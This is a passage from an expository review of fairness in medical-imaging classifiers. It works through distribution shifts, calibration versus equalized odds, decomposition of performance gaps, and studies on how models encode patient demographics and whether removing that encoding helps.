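A better score cannot remove the conflict either. Suppose the flag is all anyone can learn from the image. The best predictor that ignores the group gives every flagged patient the pooled chance of being sick, 240/410 or 59%. This predictor meets equalized odds, but it is not calibrated by group, because 59% is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. A predictor that uses the group gives flagged patients 67% in group 1 and 47% in group 2, which is correct for both. But if the hospital treats only patients with scores above 50%, it treats no one in group 2, so sensitivity is 80% in group 1 and zero in group 2. Finer scores would make this difference less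 extreme but would not generally remove it.

The results for all four basic shifts follow. "No" means the best predictor is not guaranteed to meet the criterion. Equalized odds here has to hold at every threshold.

| Shift | Calibrated by group, without A | Equalized odds, without A | Calibrated by group, with A | Equalized odds, with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome | No | No | Yes | No |
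| Prevalence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation | No | No | Yes | No |

Under covariate shift, knowing the group does not improve predictions, because the input already contains everything relevant. Error rates can still differ between groups, because one group may have more borderline cases. Under the other three shifts, the group adds information, and a model that lacks it will usually be miscalibrated for at least one group. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 50,000 training cases for each type of shift. Giving the model the group improved its predictions under every shift except covariate shift, unless the group was already obvious from the input.

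Their simulated presentation shift also shows that accuracy can differ between groups even when the model uses the true distribution of each group's data. Half of each group is sick, and a single measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 among the sick and among the healthy. The sick and healthy averages are one unit apart in one group and two units apart in the other. The best group-aware classifier is therefore right about 69% of the time in the first group and 84% of the time in the second. No training method could raise the 69% to 84% without a more informative measurement.

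Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of these settings, so requiring equal performance can rule out the best available model. A flawed model can also meet the requirement. The classifier that gave 59% to every flagged patient had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but it was wrong about both. The argument assumes that the labels are correct, that the data represent the people the model will serve, and that predicting accurately for every group is what fairness requires. Pfohl and colleagues warn against taking any of these assumptions for granted.

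### Checking whether a known difference explains a gap

A more informative audit asks whether a gap is about as large as some known difference between the groups would produce. Pfohl and colleagues pick a variable V, such as the label, and reweight the whole population until V has the same distribution as in group a. They then compare performance:

T_a = performance in group a − performance in the reweighted population

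If T_a is zero, V accounts for the group's performance. In the invented case, accuracy is 0.88 in group 1 and 0.89 in group 2. The classifier is right about 80% of sick and 90% of healthy patients everywhere, so a population with 10% sick patients would have an accuracy of

0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.89

which is exactly the figure for group 2. Prevalence explains the whole difference.

For models that do not use the group, matching on the label (V = Y) is guaranteed to work only under prevalence shift, and matching on the inputs (V = X) only under covariate shift. The method is therefore useful for testing which shift is present. With V = X, for instance, a result clearly different from zero is evidence against Y ⊥ A ∣ X.

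However, a result of zero does not rule out a fault in the model. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores the group passes the test with V = X, no matter how bad it is. Suppose a network was trained on few images of female anatomy and so makes errors on them. Under the test, the gap would appear to come from the images, when it actually comes from the training. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so the test can't replace checking whether more data or a better model would help.

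The test also needs comparable cases from both groups. These are easy to find in tabular data, where a man and a woman can have the same age, job and education, but much harder to find in images that reveal the group. In Jones and Glocker's measurements, the AUROC of networks trained to recognise a patient's sex ranged from 0.64 for photographs of the retina to 0.99 for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. If nearly every X-ray is recognisably a man's or a woman's, hardly any men's images are comparable to a given woman's. The best predictor then behaves as though it had been given the group as an input, and Y ⊥ A ∣ X appears to hold whatever shift produced the data.

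### When selection hides the error

All of this assumes that the sample represents the population. Selection bias can make an audit look perfect even when the model is wrong. Pfohl and colleagues work out when this happens, which depends largely on what determines who enters the dataset.

If entry into the dataset depends only on the inputs or the group, the best group-aware model remains calibrated for everyone. If it depends only on the label, the model's scores will be wrong, but in the same way for each group. Suppose the dataset includes 80% of sick people and 40% of healthy people. This doubles everyone's apparent odds of being sick, so a person whose true risk is 40% gets a score of 57%, whichever group they belong to.

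The serious case is entry that depends on both label and group. In one of the simulations, the dataset includes 80% of the healthy people in both groups but 50% of the sick people in one group and only 25% in the other. For two people with the same true risk of 40%, the odds work out as

0.40/0.60 × 0.50/0.80 = 0.42, a score of 29%

0.40/0.60 × 0.25/0.80 = 0.21, a score of 17%

A model with these scores is perfectly calibrated for each group in the selected data. It would also appear calibrated on a test set from the same source, because the same people are missing from it. The error can be detected only with information about people who never entered the data, such as a survey of the general population.

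### Splitting a gap into parts

When a model does worse in one group, the gap can come from differences in the inputs, in how the outcome depends on the inputs, or both. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a way to measure how much each contributes. They designed it for a model that is trained in one setting and used in another, but it works for any two distributions P and Q, including those of two groups.

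It starts from conditional losses. R_P(x) is the model's average loss in P on cases with input x, and R_Q(x) is the same for Q. (R stands for "risk" here, not for the classifier's score.) The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both P and Q, so Cai and colleagues introduce a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The gap then splits into three terms:

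E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last terms on the right change the mix of inputs while holding the conditional loss fixed, and the middle term changes how the outcome depends on the inputs for a fixed mix.

Suppose the only input is an age band. These figures are invented:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Share of P | 80% | 20% |
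| Share of Q | 40% | 60% |
| Share of S | 60% | 40% |
| Loss in P, R_P | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss in Q, R_Q | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The average loss is 0.8 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.14 in P and 0.4 · 0.10 + 0.6 · 0.40 = 0.28 in Q, a gap of 0.14. Moving from P to Q by way of S gives:

| Step | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From P to S, with the losses of P | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.04 |
| From the losses of P to those of Q, on S | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.04 |
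| From S to Q, with the losses of Q | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.06 |

So 0.10 of the gap arises because Q has more older people, who are harder to predict in both groups. The other 0.04 arises because older people in Q are harder to predict than older people in P.

This example uses round numbers for the shares of S. Cai and colleagues' formula makes S(x) proportional to P(x)Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which would give shares of 64% and 36% here and change the terms to about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07. They found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of S. They also caution that the division between the two outer terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it's safer to add them together.

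With many inputs, there are too many combinations to list, so the method trains a second classifier to distinguish cases from P from cases from Q. It gives more weight to cases that are hard to classify, since they could have come from either distribution.

Cai and colleagues proposed a remedy for each term and tested the remedies on census data, where the task was to predict whether someone has a job. A model trained on a general sample with too many people aged 25 or under reached 69% accuracy on the whole population. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the step from P to S, which suggested that older people were in the data but had too little weight. Reweighting raised accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained no one over 25, most of the loss came from the step from S to Q. Reweighting could not supply the missing ages, but adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66%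 to 73%.

The middle term dominated when they trained a model in West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

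### Why the terms do not match spurious and genuine

The division between the middle term and the outer terms doesn't match the division between real group differences and accidents of sampling. In the education example, the difference between the states was real throughout, but it changed P(Y ∣ X) only because a column was missing. With the column restored, the same difference becomes a difference in inputs.

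The invented hospital illustrates this for the outer terms. Whether its classifier relied on chest drains or on large air pockets, its success with a given case depended on that feature and not on the patient's sex. Among sick patients, then, the losses given the feature are identical for men and women. The decomposition therefore assigns the entire 12-point gap in sensitivity to the inputs, both when the classifier uses the shortcut and when it uses the real difference in the disease.

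| | Spurious | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ | More men than women have a drain | More men than women have a large air pocket |
| Meaning of inputs differs | A drain is a stronger sign of pneumothorax in women than in men | An unrecorded risk factor is more common in one group |

The lower left entry could arise in CheXpert, where drains are more common in men than in women among patients without a pneumothorax. If a spreadsheet recorded only whether each patient had a drain, the chance of a pneumothorax given a drain would differ between the sexes, even though the drain is a shortcut for both.

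The terms also depend on how the input is represented. Cai and colleagues studied networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One network was trained to produce representations that look alike in both periods. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy through differences in the representation but more through changes in the relationship between the representation and the label, and it did no better overall.

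Later methods give finer detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar split, then searches for subgroups in which the model's performance drops a lot and for the variables involved. A hospital can use the results to decide where to investigate, but it needs evidence from outside the dataset to judge whether the difference will last.

### Two findings on census data

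Two studies of American census data seem to disagree about whether P(Y ∣ X) differs between demographic groups at all. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested how well models transfer from one group to another. They trained a model on the largest group in a dataset, for example white men, and applied it to the smallest, for example non-white women. They then compared its error with the lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve on the smaller group:

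relative regret = (error of the transferred model / lowest achievable error) − 1

If the transferred model is wrong 26% of the time and the best model 25% of the time, the relative regret is 4%. Liu and colleagues found small regret in all five datasets they tried, including one on income and one on public health insurance. They concluded that P(Y ∣ X) largely transfers between these groups.

Pfohl and colleagues used the same two census tasks, with data from California. The tasks are to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 and whether a person under a certain age and income has public health insurance. They removed race from the inputs, then measured whether adding a combined race and ethnicity variable improved the predictions. On the insurance task, it improved them for nearly every group, and matching groups on the other inputs generally failed to explain the differences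 in performance. On the income task, the improvements were smaller, and the other inputs explained more of the differences. So at least for insurance, people with the same recorded details have different chances of being covered depending on their group.

The findings are compatible, mainly because the studies measure different things. Relative regret counts only wrong yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model trained on one group gives a woman from another group a 40% chance of having public insurance, and the true figure for people like her is 30%. The answer is "no" either way, so the regret is zero, but knowing her group would improve the probability. Pfohl and colleagues look at probabilities as well as decisions, and describe the miscalibration on both tasks as minor. Both sets of results are consistent with small but widespread errors in the scores.

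The choice of groups may also matter. In Pfohl and colleagues' data, 51% of Black people in the insurance task had public coverage, against 29% of Asian people and 30% of white people. A category such as "non-white women" combines Black and Asian women, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Regret may also be understated for small groups, because the lowest achievable error has to be estimated, and a model fitted to a small group may fall well short of the best one. Pfohl and colleagues saw a similar problem on the income task, where the scores were inaccurate for a mixed category of only 8,910 people, compared with 412,572 in the white category. They suspect that scarce data was partly responsible.

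Liu and colleagues found much larger differences between places. They examined 169 pairs of states, cities or years. In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, a change in P(Y ∣ X) accounted for over half of the fall. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) later assembled 7,650 shifts between places from census data. It gives the same explanation, that such changes are common in tables because important variables are missing. They should be rarer in images, since a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

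An income model trained in California lost about ten percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predictions changed most and found many college graduates in business, legal and educational jobs. They identified this group statistically, but they suspected that language mattered because they knew that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added a missing census variable, English proficiency, the loss shrank to about two points. The same variable did not significantly improve the model's performance in South Dakota.

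### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

In both the insurance and pneumothorax examples, an analyst can establish that groups differ without knowing why. *No Fair Lunch* argues that this problem is fundamental. It presents pairs of medical examples in which a model should use the difference between groups in one case and ignore it in the other. No one can distinguish the causal structures of the two cases by analyzing the observed data.

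Suppose the table with prevalences of 20% and 10% came from a skin clinic with 1,000 records per group. The disease may be half as common in group 2, or it may be equally common in both groups, at 20%, with group 2 having worse access to the clinic. In the second case, 225 out of 1,125 people in group 2 would be sick, and if 125 of those never reached the clinic, the archive would contain 1,000 people, 100 of them sick. Every number in the archive would be the same in both cases, as long as the missing patients' skin looks like that of the sick patients who came.

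The general argument, which Jones and Glocker restate, can be set out in steps:

1. A training set, however large, reveals only how X, Y and A are distributed among the cases in it.
2. More than one causal history can produce the same distribution.
3. These histories call for different predictions in the setting where the model is supposed to work. If everyone had equal access to the clinic, a flagged patient in group 2 would have a 47% chance of being sick under the first history and a 67% chance under the second.
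4. A method that uses nothing but the training set produces the same model whichever history is true.
5. Any such method is therefore wrong under at least one of them.

The conclusion applies to fairness metrics as well as training methods, because a metric computed on the same data has the same value under both causal histories. Anyone who chooses a method or a metric is assuming a causal history, whether or not they state it.

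The second step does not always hold, because some histories do leave traces in the data. Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups, everyone reaches the clinic, and doctors record half the sick patients in group 2 as healthy. Of the 900 people labelled healthy, 100 are really sick, and the classifier flags 80 of those along with 80 of the 800 who are well. Its apparent false positive rate is 160/900, or 18%, but the rate in the archive is 10%, so this history can be ruled out. If the rate in an archive were 18%, however, the cause could be either mislabelling or healthy skin in group 2 looking more like diseased skin. *No Fair Lunch* accepts that tests of conditional independence may be enough in fields where only a few causal structures are plausible, but doubts that medical imaging is such a field, because its scanners, patients and diagnostic routines vary so much.

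The third step depends on where the model will be used. If it will serve the same clinic, and the same barriers still keep people away, 47% is the right answer under both histories, so nobody needs to choose between them. The choice matters when access improves, when another hospital adopts the model, or when the developers want to know what a fair clinic would see.

The way out is through the fourth step, by using something other than the training set. *No Fair Lunch* has a pair of examples for each of three types of shift, and in each pair different outside facts would help to decide:

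| What the data show | A difference the model should use | A difference it should ignore | What could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease is more common in one group | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Some racial groups have worse access to dermatologists | Disease rates in the whole population, records of who was referred |
| A disease looks different in two groups | Breast density differs between men and women | Patients in some places have ultrasound scans at a later stage of disease | Known anatomy, the stage of disease at each scan |
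| Similar images have different labels | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Labelling software reads some languages badly | A sample relabelled by one standard, the diagnostic rules where the model will be used |

Some of this knowledge is easy to get. Castro and colleagues stress that causal structure usually becomes clear only from background details, such as who produced the labels and what information they had. A line in the documentation may be enough to show that the labels came from biopsies. Other facts are hard or impossible to get, especially facts about people who never entered the data. Some of the questions also require ethical judgment. *No Fair Lunch* suggests that a team ask whether there is a known biological mechanism, and also whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the information.

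For the pneumothorax classifier, the hospital could start with treatment records. If they show when each patient received a drain and when the X-ray was taken, the hospital can check whether the gap between men and women remains in images taken before treatment. Without such records, it can still experiment on the model, for instance by altering the images.

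## Group membership in a model's representations, and the effect of removing it

The hospital can also examine the representation Z, the list of numbers into which its classifier turns each X-ray. Researchers can often work out a patient's sex, age or race from such a list, even though nobody gave the model that information. Some take this as a sign of bias and train models so that the list no longer reveals the group. Whether that is wise depends on three claims, which need separate evidence:

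- Encoding: another model can predict the group from Z better than chance.
- Use: the classifier relies on that information when it computes its score.
- Harm: this reliance makes the predictions worse or less fair for someone.

A model can encode sex without using it in its predictions, and using it can be harmless. For example, a model may correctly give a woman a higher risk of breast cancer than a man with the same shadow on the scan.

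### Encoding without use

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether Z encodes the group. They freeze the trained network h, replace the final part g with a new layer, and train that layer to predict the group from Z. If the layer succeeds, Z encodes the group.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why a successful probe does not establish use. The new layer learns its own weights, so it may combine the numbers in Z in a way that the classifier never does. Suppose Z consists of just two numbers, with these invented values:

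| Patient | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ | z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick man | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sick woman | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Healthy man | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

A classifier that adds the two numbers finds every sick patient and gives both sexes the same scores, even though a probe that subtracts them identifies sex perfectly. In another model, a single combination of numbers might reveal both disease and sex. A probe would identify sex equally well in that model, but the classifier could hardly avoid using sex.

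Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and use separately in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They ran 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through six foundation models, large networks that others had already trained on broad data. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

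| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read from the model's representations, and removing it had almost no effect on performance. Heart failure was harder to read, but removing it had a much larger effect. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the patients' records explained about half the variation in these drops in performance.

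Performance gaps between groups did not correspond to how strongly the model encoded group membership or how much it used it. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, irregular heartbeat and age together from the model's representations, AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow. AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, dozens of times more than it fell when race was removed.

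The method removes only linear information. A more flexible probe could still recover sex from the altered representation with an AUROC of 0.97, so a more flexible classifier might still use it. In a repeat of the test on five attributes with a nonlinear method, sex and race again mattered least. However, a network trained end to end on one disease could behave differently from a simple classifier on top of a frozen network.

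### The case for concern

Worry about models encoding group membership grew after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.99, even with poor-quality or partial images. It is still unclear which features the networks rely on. Gichoya and colleagues also found that models trained only to detect disease encode race, and concluded that such models risk using it in their decisions.

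Radiologists don't seem able to tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, though models can. In 2025, Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and on race they did barely better than guessing. A probe on the vision-language model in the same study identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The model's rate of missed disease also differed more between groups than the radiologists' did.

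*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly. The networks seemed to be predicting race indirectly, from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

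The broadest evidence that links encoding to unfair results comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of

- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or pneumothorax, and recognising X-rays with no finding
- four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex combined with race
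- six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starts for each

They measured encoding with a linear probe, and unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. Models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and the gap was 0.82 for age in the no-finding task, 0.81 for age in detecting enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax. Some gaps between patients over 80 and those under 40 reached 30 percentage points. Networks they trained on photographs of skin and the retina also encoded demographic attributes and had gaps.

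These strong correlations do not show that the models used shortcuts. When a disease is more common in one group, even a good model will usually have unequal error rates. It will also tend to encode the group, because anything that predicts the disease then helps predict the group. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Stronger evidence would come from deliberately varying the encoding, as Brown and colleagues do in their shortcut test.

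### Methods for removing group information

Adversarial training is the best-known way to remove group information. While the main network learns to diagnose, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from Z. Training adjusts h and g to minimise

(diagnosis loss) − λ · (adversary's loss)

so the main network does well when its diagnoses are right and the adversary's guesses are wrong. The number λ sets the weight of the second aim, and with λ = 0 this is ordinary ERM. Yang and colleagues used a version called DANN. In the class-conditional version, CDANN, the adversary also takes the label into account, so it has to tell women from men who have the same diagnosis.

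Other methods remove group information without an adversary. Distribution matching adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance between the groups' representations. Linear erasure edits a representation after it has been learned, so that a linear probe can no longer predict group membership from it.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, used a less direct method that does not require group labels. They distorted the training images with random rotations, shears, changes of scale and a fisheye effect. Using probes, they then found less demographic information in the models. Differences in error rate on chest X-rays shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. For models that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, the differences shrank by 53% between age groups and 31% between the sexes, but those scans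 came from only 272 patients.

### Results at the same hospital and elsewhere

Removal worked well, by the measure Yang and colleagues chose, on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. For enlarged hearts, the ERM models' rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. DANN and a reweighting method called GroupDRO could close this gap with little change in AUROC. Results were similar for the skin and eye images.

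In the no-finding task, models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. The fairer models also had lower average precision, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are correct across thresholds. One would expect this if part of the original gap reflected real differences in how common disease was.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five datasets from other places. Models with a high AUROC at the first hospital generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but models that were fair at the first hospital were not reliably fair elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the fairness gaps between age groups at the first hospital and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For detecting pneumothorax, with groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer at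 the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

A model with almost no gap in error rates between the sexes on one dataset can develop one on another. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

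A hospital that buys software usually cannot retrain it and may have to choose among finished models. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for making this choice using only data from the first hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps between groups at other sites, on average, than the models with the smallest gap at the first hospital. Of the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps at other sites. The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing many resamples of the same 42 settings, so they are not a good indication of how large the advantage is.

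### The argument against removing everything

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that a representation with no trace of the group is the wrong goal. They distinguish two versions of the goal. Marginal invariance requires that Z have the same distribution in every group:

Z ⊥ A

The classifier computes its score from Z alone. If Z has the same distribution for women and men, the scores do too, and a single threshold flags the same share of each group. Marginal invariance therefore implies demographic parity, even if the disease is more common in one group.

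When it is not, parity forces errors. Let π_a be the prevalence in group a, e_a the share of the group that the classifier gets wrong, and q the share it flags, which under parity is the same in both groups. The share flagged can differ from the prevalence only through mistakes, so |q − π_a| ≤ e_a for each group. Adding the two inequalities gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20. Suppose each group has 1,000 people:

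| Share flagged in both groups | Fewest errors among the 300 sick and 700 healthy | Fewest errors among the 100 sick and 900 healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 missed | none |
| 20% | 100 missed | 100 false alarms |
| 30% | none | 200 false alarms |

In each row the errors add up to 200 per 1,000, or 0.20, and they can all fall on one group. Equalized odds also fails. In the middle row, for example, the classifier finds two thirds of the sick people in the first group and all of them in the second.

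Class-conditional invariance is less restrictive. It requires the same distribution only among people with the same label:

Z ⊥ A ∣ Y

By the same reasoning, sick women then have the same distribution of scores as sick men, and healthy women have the same distribution as healthy men. A single threshold therefore gives both groups equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which is equalized odds. The model can still flag different shares of the two groups if their prevalences differ. Class-conditional invariance also holds when prevalence changes, as long as the distribution of images for each label stays the same, whereas marginal invariance does not, because a group with more sick people will have more of the representations that sick people's images produce.

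However, class-conditional invariance has drawbacks of its own. It generally conflicts with calibration by group when prevalence differs. It can also hide real differences in severity. In one version of the invented hospital, 80 of 100 sick men but only 50 of 100 sick women have a large air pocket. If their representations must have the same distribution, some women with small pockets have to end up where men with large pockets do, or the other way round. The same Z then stands for a different severity in each sex. To achieve this, the network has to treat similar images of men and women differently, so it needs to detect sex in order to hide it. (The distance between groups with the same label, called latent separation, has another use as a guide to data collection.)

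Equal error rates do not require removing group membership from the representation Z. A hospital could leave Z unchanged and adjust the scores or thresholds. On one census dataset, parity reduced performance less when Parikh and colleagues aligned only the scores (AUROC 0.81) than when they aligned the whole representation (AUROC 0.71).

### Experiments on tables and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested the argument with 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays from CheXpert. On the tabular data they used fair normalizing flows, which estimate the distribution of each group's data and learn a reversible mapping that makes the groups overlap. They varied how strongly they aligned the groups and the difference in prevalence between them.

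Two of the datasets, Adult and Dutch, come from censuses. The task in Adult is to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000, and in Dutch, whether someone has a high-level job. For the runs below, Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women with a positive label. After that, about 6% of women and 31% of men in the Adult training data had high incomes, and 20% of women and 62% of men in the Dutch data had high-level jobs.

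| Dataset and method | AUROC for the task | AUROC for reading sex from Z | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ERM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ERM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

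Marginal alignment almost eliminated the parity gap, but it made the models much less accurate and widened the equalized odds gap. Among people with the same label, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.85 on Adult and 0.79 on Dutch. This makes sense because when the groups have different shares of positive labels, their overall distributions can match only if the model represents men and women with the same label differently.

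The equalized odds gap widened in four of the five tabular datasets and narrowed in the fifth, which concerns reoffending. The Adult result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the aligned model flagged few people of either sex, and the gap was only 0.06. On the Dutch data, the gap stayed large at both thresholds.

The class-conditional results are less certain than they appear in the table, because a seed-by-seed listing in the paper's appendix gives different figures. It lists equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for these models on Adult and 0.06 to 0.07 on Dutch. By those figures, class-conditional alignment did not improve on ERM on either dataset. The two sets of figures may come from different settings, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

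The X-ray results are more favourable to removal. Under ERM, probes predicted sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.98. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the strongest marginal alignment reduced this to 0.62 and halved the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05. A weaker setting reduced the gap to 0.02. AUROC for the disease stayed at 0.83 or 0.84, although calibration became less equal between the sexes. Prevalence differed by only about ten percentage points here, so parity required fewer errors than in the census data, and the removal was also far from complete.

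### Incomplete removal as an explanation

If completely removing group information does harm, the success of earlier studies needs another explanation. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the methods in those studies probably did not remove the information as intended. The penalty they used may have helped as any mild regularization can, by discouraging the network from relying too heavily on one kind of feature.

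In tests of the adversarial methods DANN and CDANN on CheXpert, with eight adversary strengths, probes could still predict patients' sex from the trained models' representations with an AUROC of about 0.95. Yet the equalized odds gap for edema under DANN was only 0.03, so a small gap does not prove that a method has removed any group information. A newly trained probe can detect information that the adversary failed to detect.

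In a smaller exploration of 51 configurations, with one random start each, the methods that came closest to complete removal tended to reduce accuracy. One of them brought the probes down to chance but lowered the AUROC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. A useless model that gives every patient the same output would also leave the probes at chance. After some linear erasure methods, linear probes failed to recover sex, but nonlinear probes still recovered it with an AUROC above 0.8.

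This explanation is also plausible for Yang and colleagues' results, but nobody has shown that it is correct. Yang and colleagues measured encoding with linear probes, which could have missed nonlinear information. The improvements Wang and colleagues achieved with distorted images also came with partial removal of group information.

### Where the two sides agree

Yang and colleagues think models should sometimes use demographic attributes. Where sex is a cause of a disease, as with breast cancer, they think a model's reliance on it should match the true effect. They leave it to whoever deploys the model to decide whether it should use race as a stand-in for causes such as poverty. They also warn that enforcing equal error rates can harm calibration and lead to levelling down.

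Parikh and colleagues accept that demographic shortcuts are a danger. All the ERM models in their experiments encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required. They recommend reducing this encoding to the lowest level at which predictions remain accurate, robust and fair.

Both sides therefore support some reduction in demographic information but oppose removing it without regard to the disease. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give encoding as a warning sign. Yang and colleagues have evidence that the level of encoding helps in choosing a model for a new hospital when no data from that hospital are available. Parikh and colleagues did not test their X-ray models at a new hospital, so their results don't contradict this. But the proof about parity shows that the best level of encoding is generally above zero when prevalence really differs between groups. Neither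 study offers a way to calculate that level in advance.

### How easily a model can tell groups apart

The effect of group information also depends on how much of it the image contains. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) call this subgroup separability in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They trained networks to recognise sex, age, race or skin tone in five medical datasets, testing eleven dataset-attribute pairs in total. AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.986, and was above 0.9 for every attribute tested on chest X-rays and below 0.9 for every attribute tested on skin and retina photographs.

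A formula that Jones and Glocker take from basic probability theory shows why this matters:

p(y ∣ x) = Σ_a p(y ∣ x, a) · p(a ∣ x)

The chance that an image has a positive label is an average of the chances in each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the training data and are the same for every image.

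Suppose 80% of both men and women with a certain kind of image are sick, but doctors have recorded half of the sick women as healthy. In the training data, 80% of these men are then labeled sick, but only 40% of these women are.

| Training data | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|
| Sex is obvious from the image | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sex is invisible, half are women | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sex is invisible, 80% are women | 0.48 | 0.48 |

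At a threshold of 0.5, the model in the first row misses the women and flags the men. The model in the second row flags everyone, because the correct labels for men outweigh the wrong ones for women. The model in the third row misses everyone. It has no gap between the sexes, so an audit of group differences would find nothing wrong.

The first row matches the earlier experiment with mislabelled patients, in which Jones and colleagues found a significant fall in accuracy only where the AUROC for recognising the group was above 0.9. Networks trained on the wrong labels encoded group membership more strongly where it was easier to recognise from the images, but this relation was not significant with the original labels. Strong encoding could therefore be a symptom of biased labels, but not a reliable one, because Parikh and colleagues also found sex strongly encoded in an ERM model trained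 on unaltered X-ray data.

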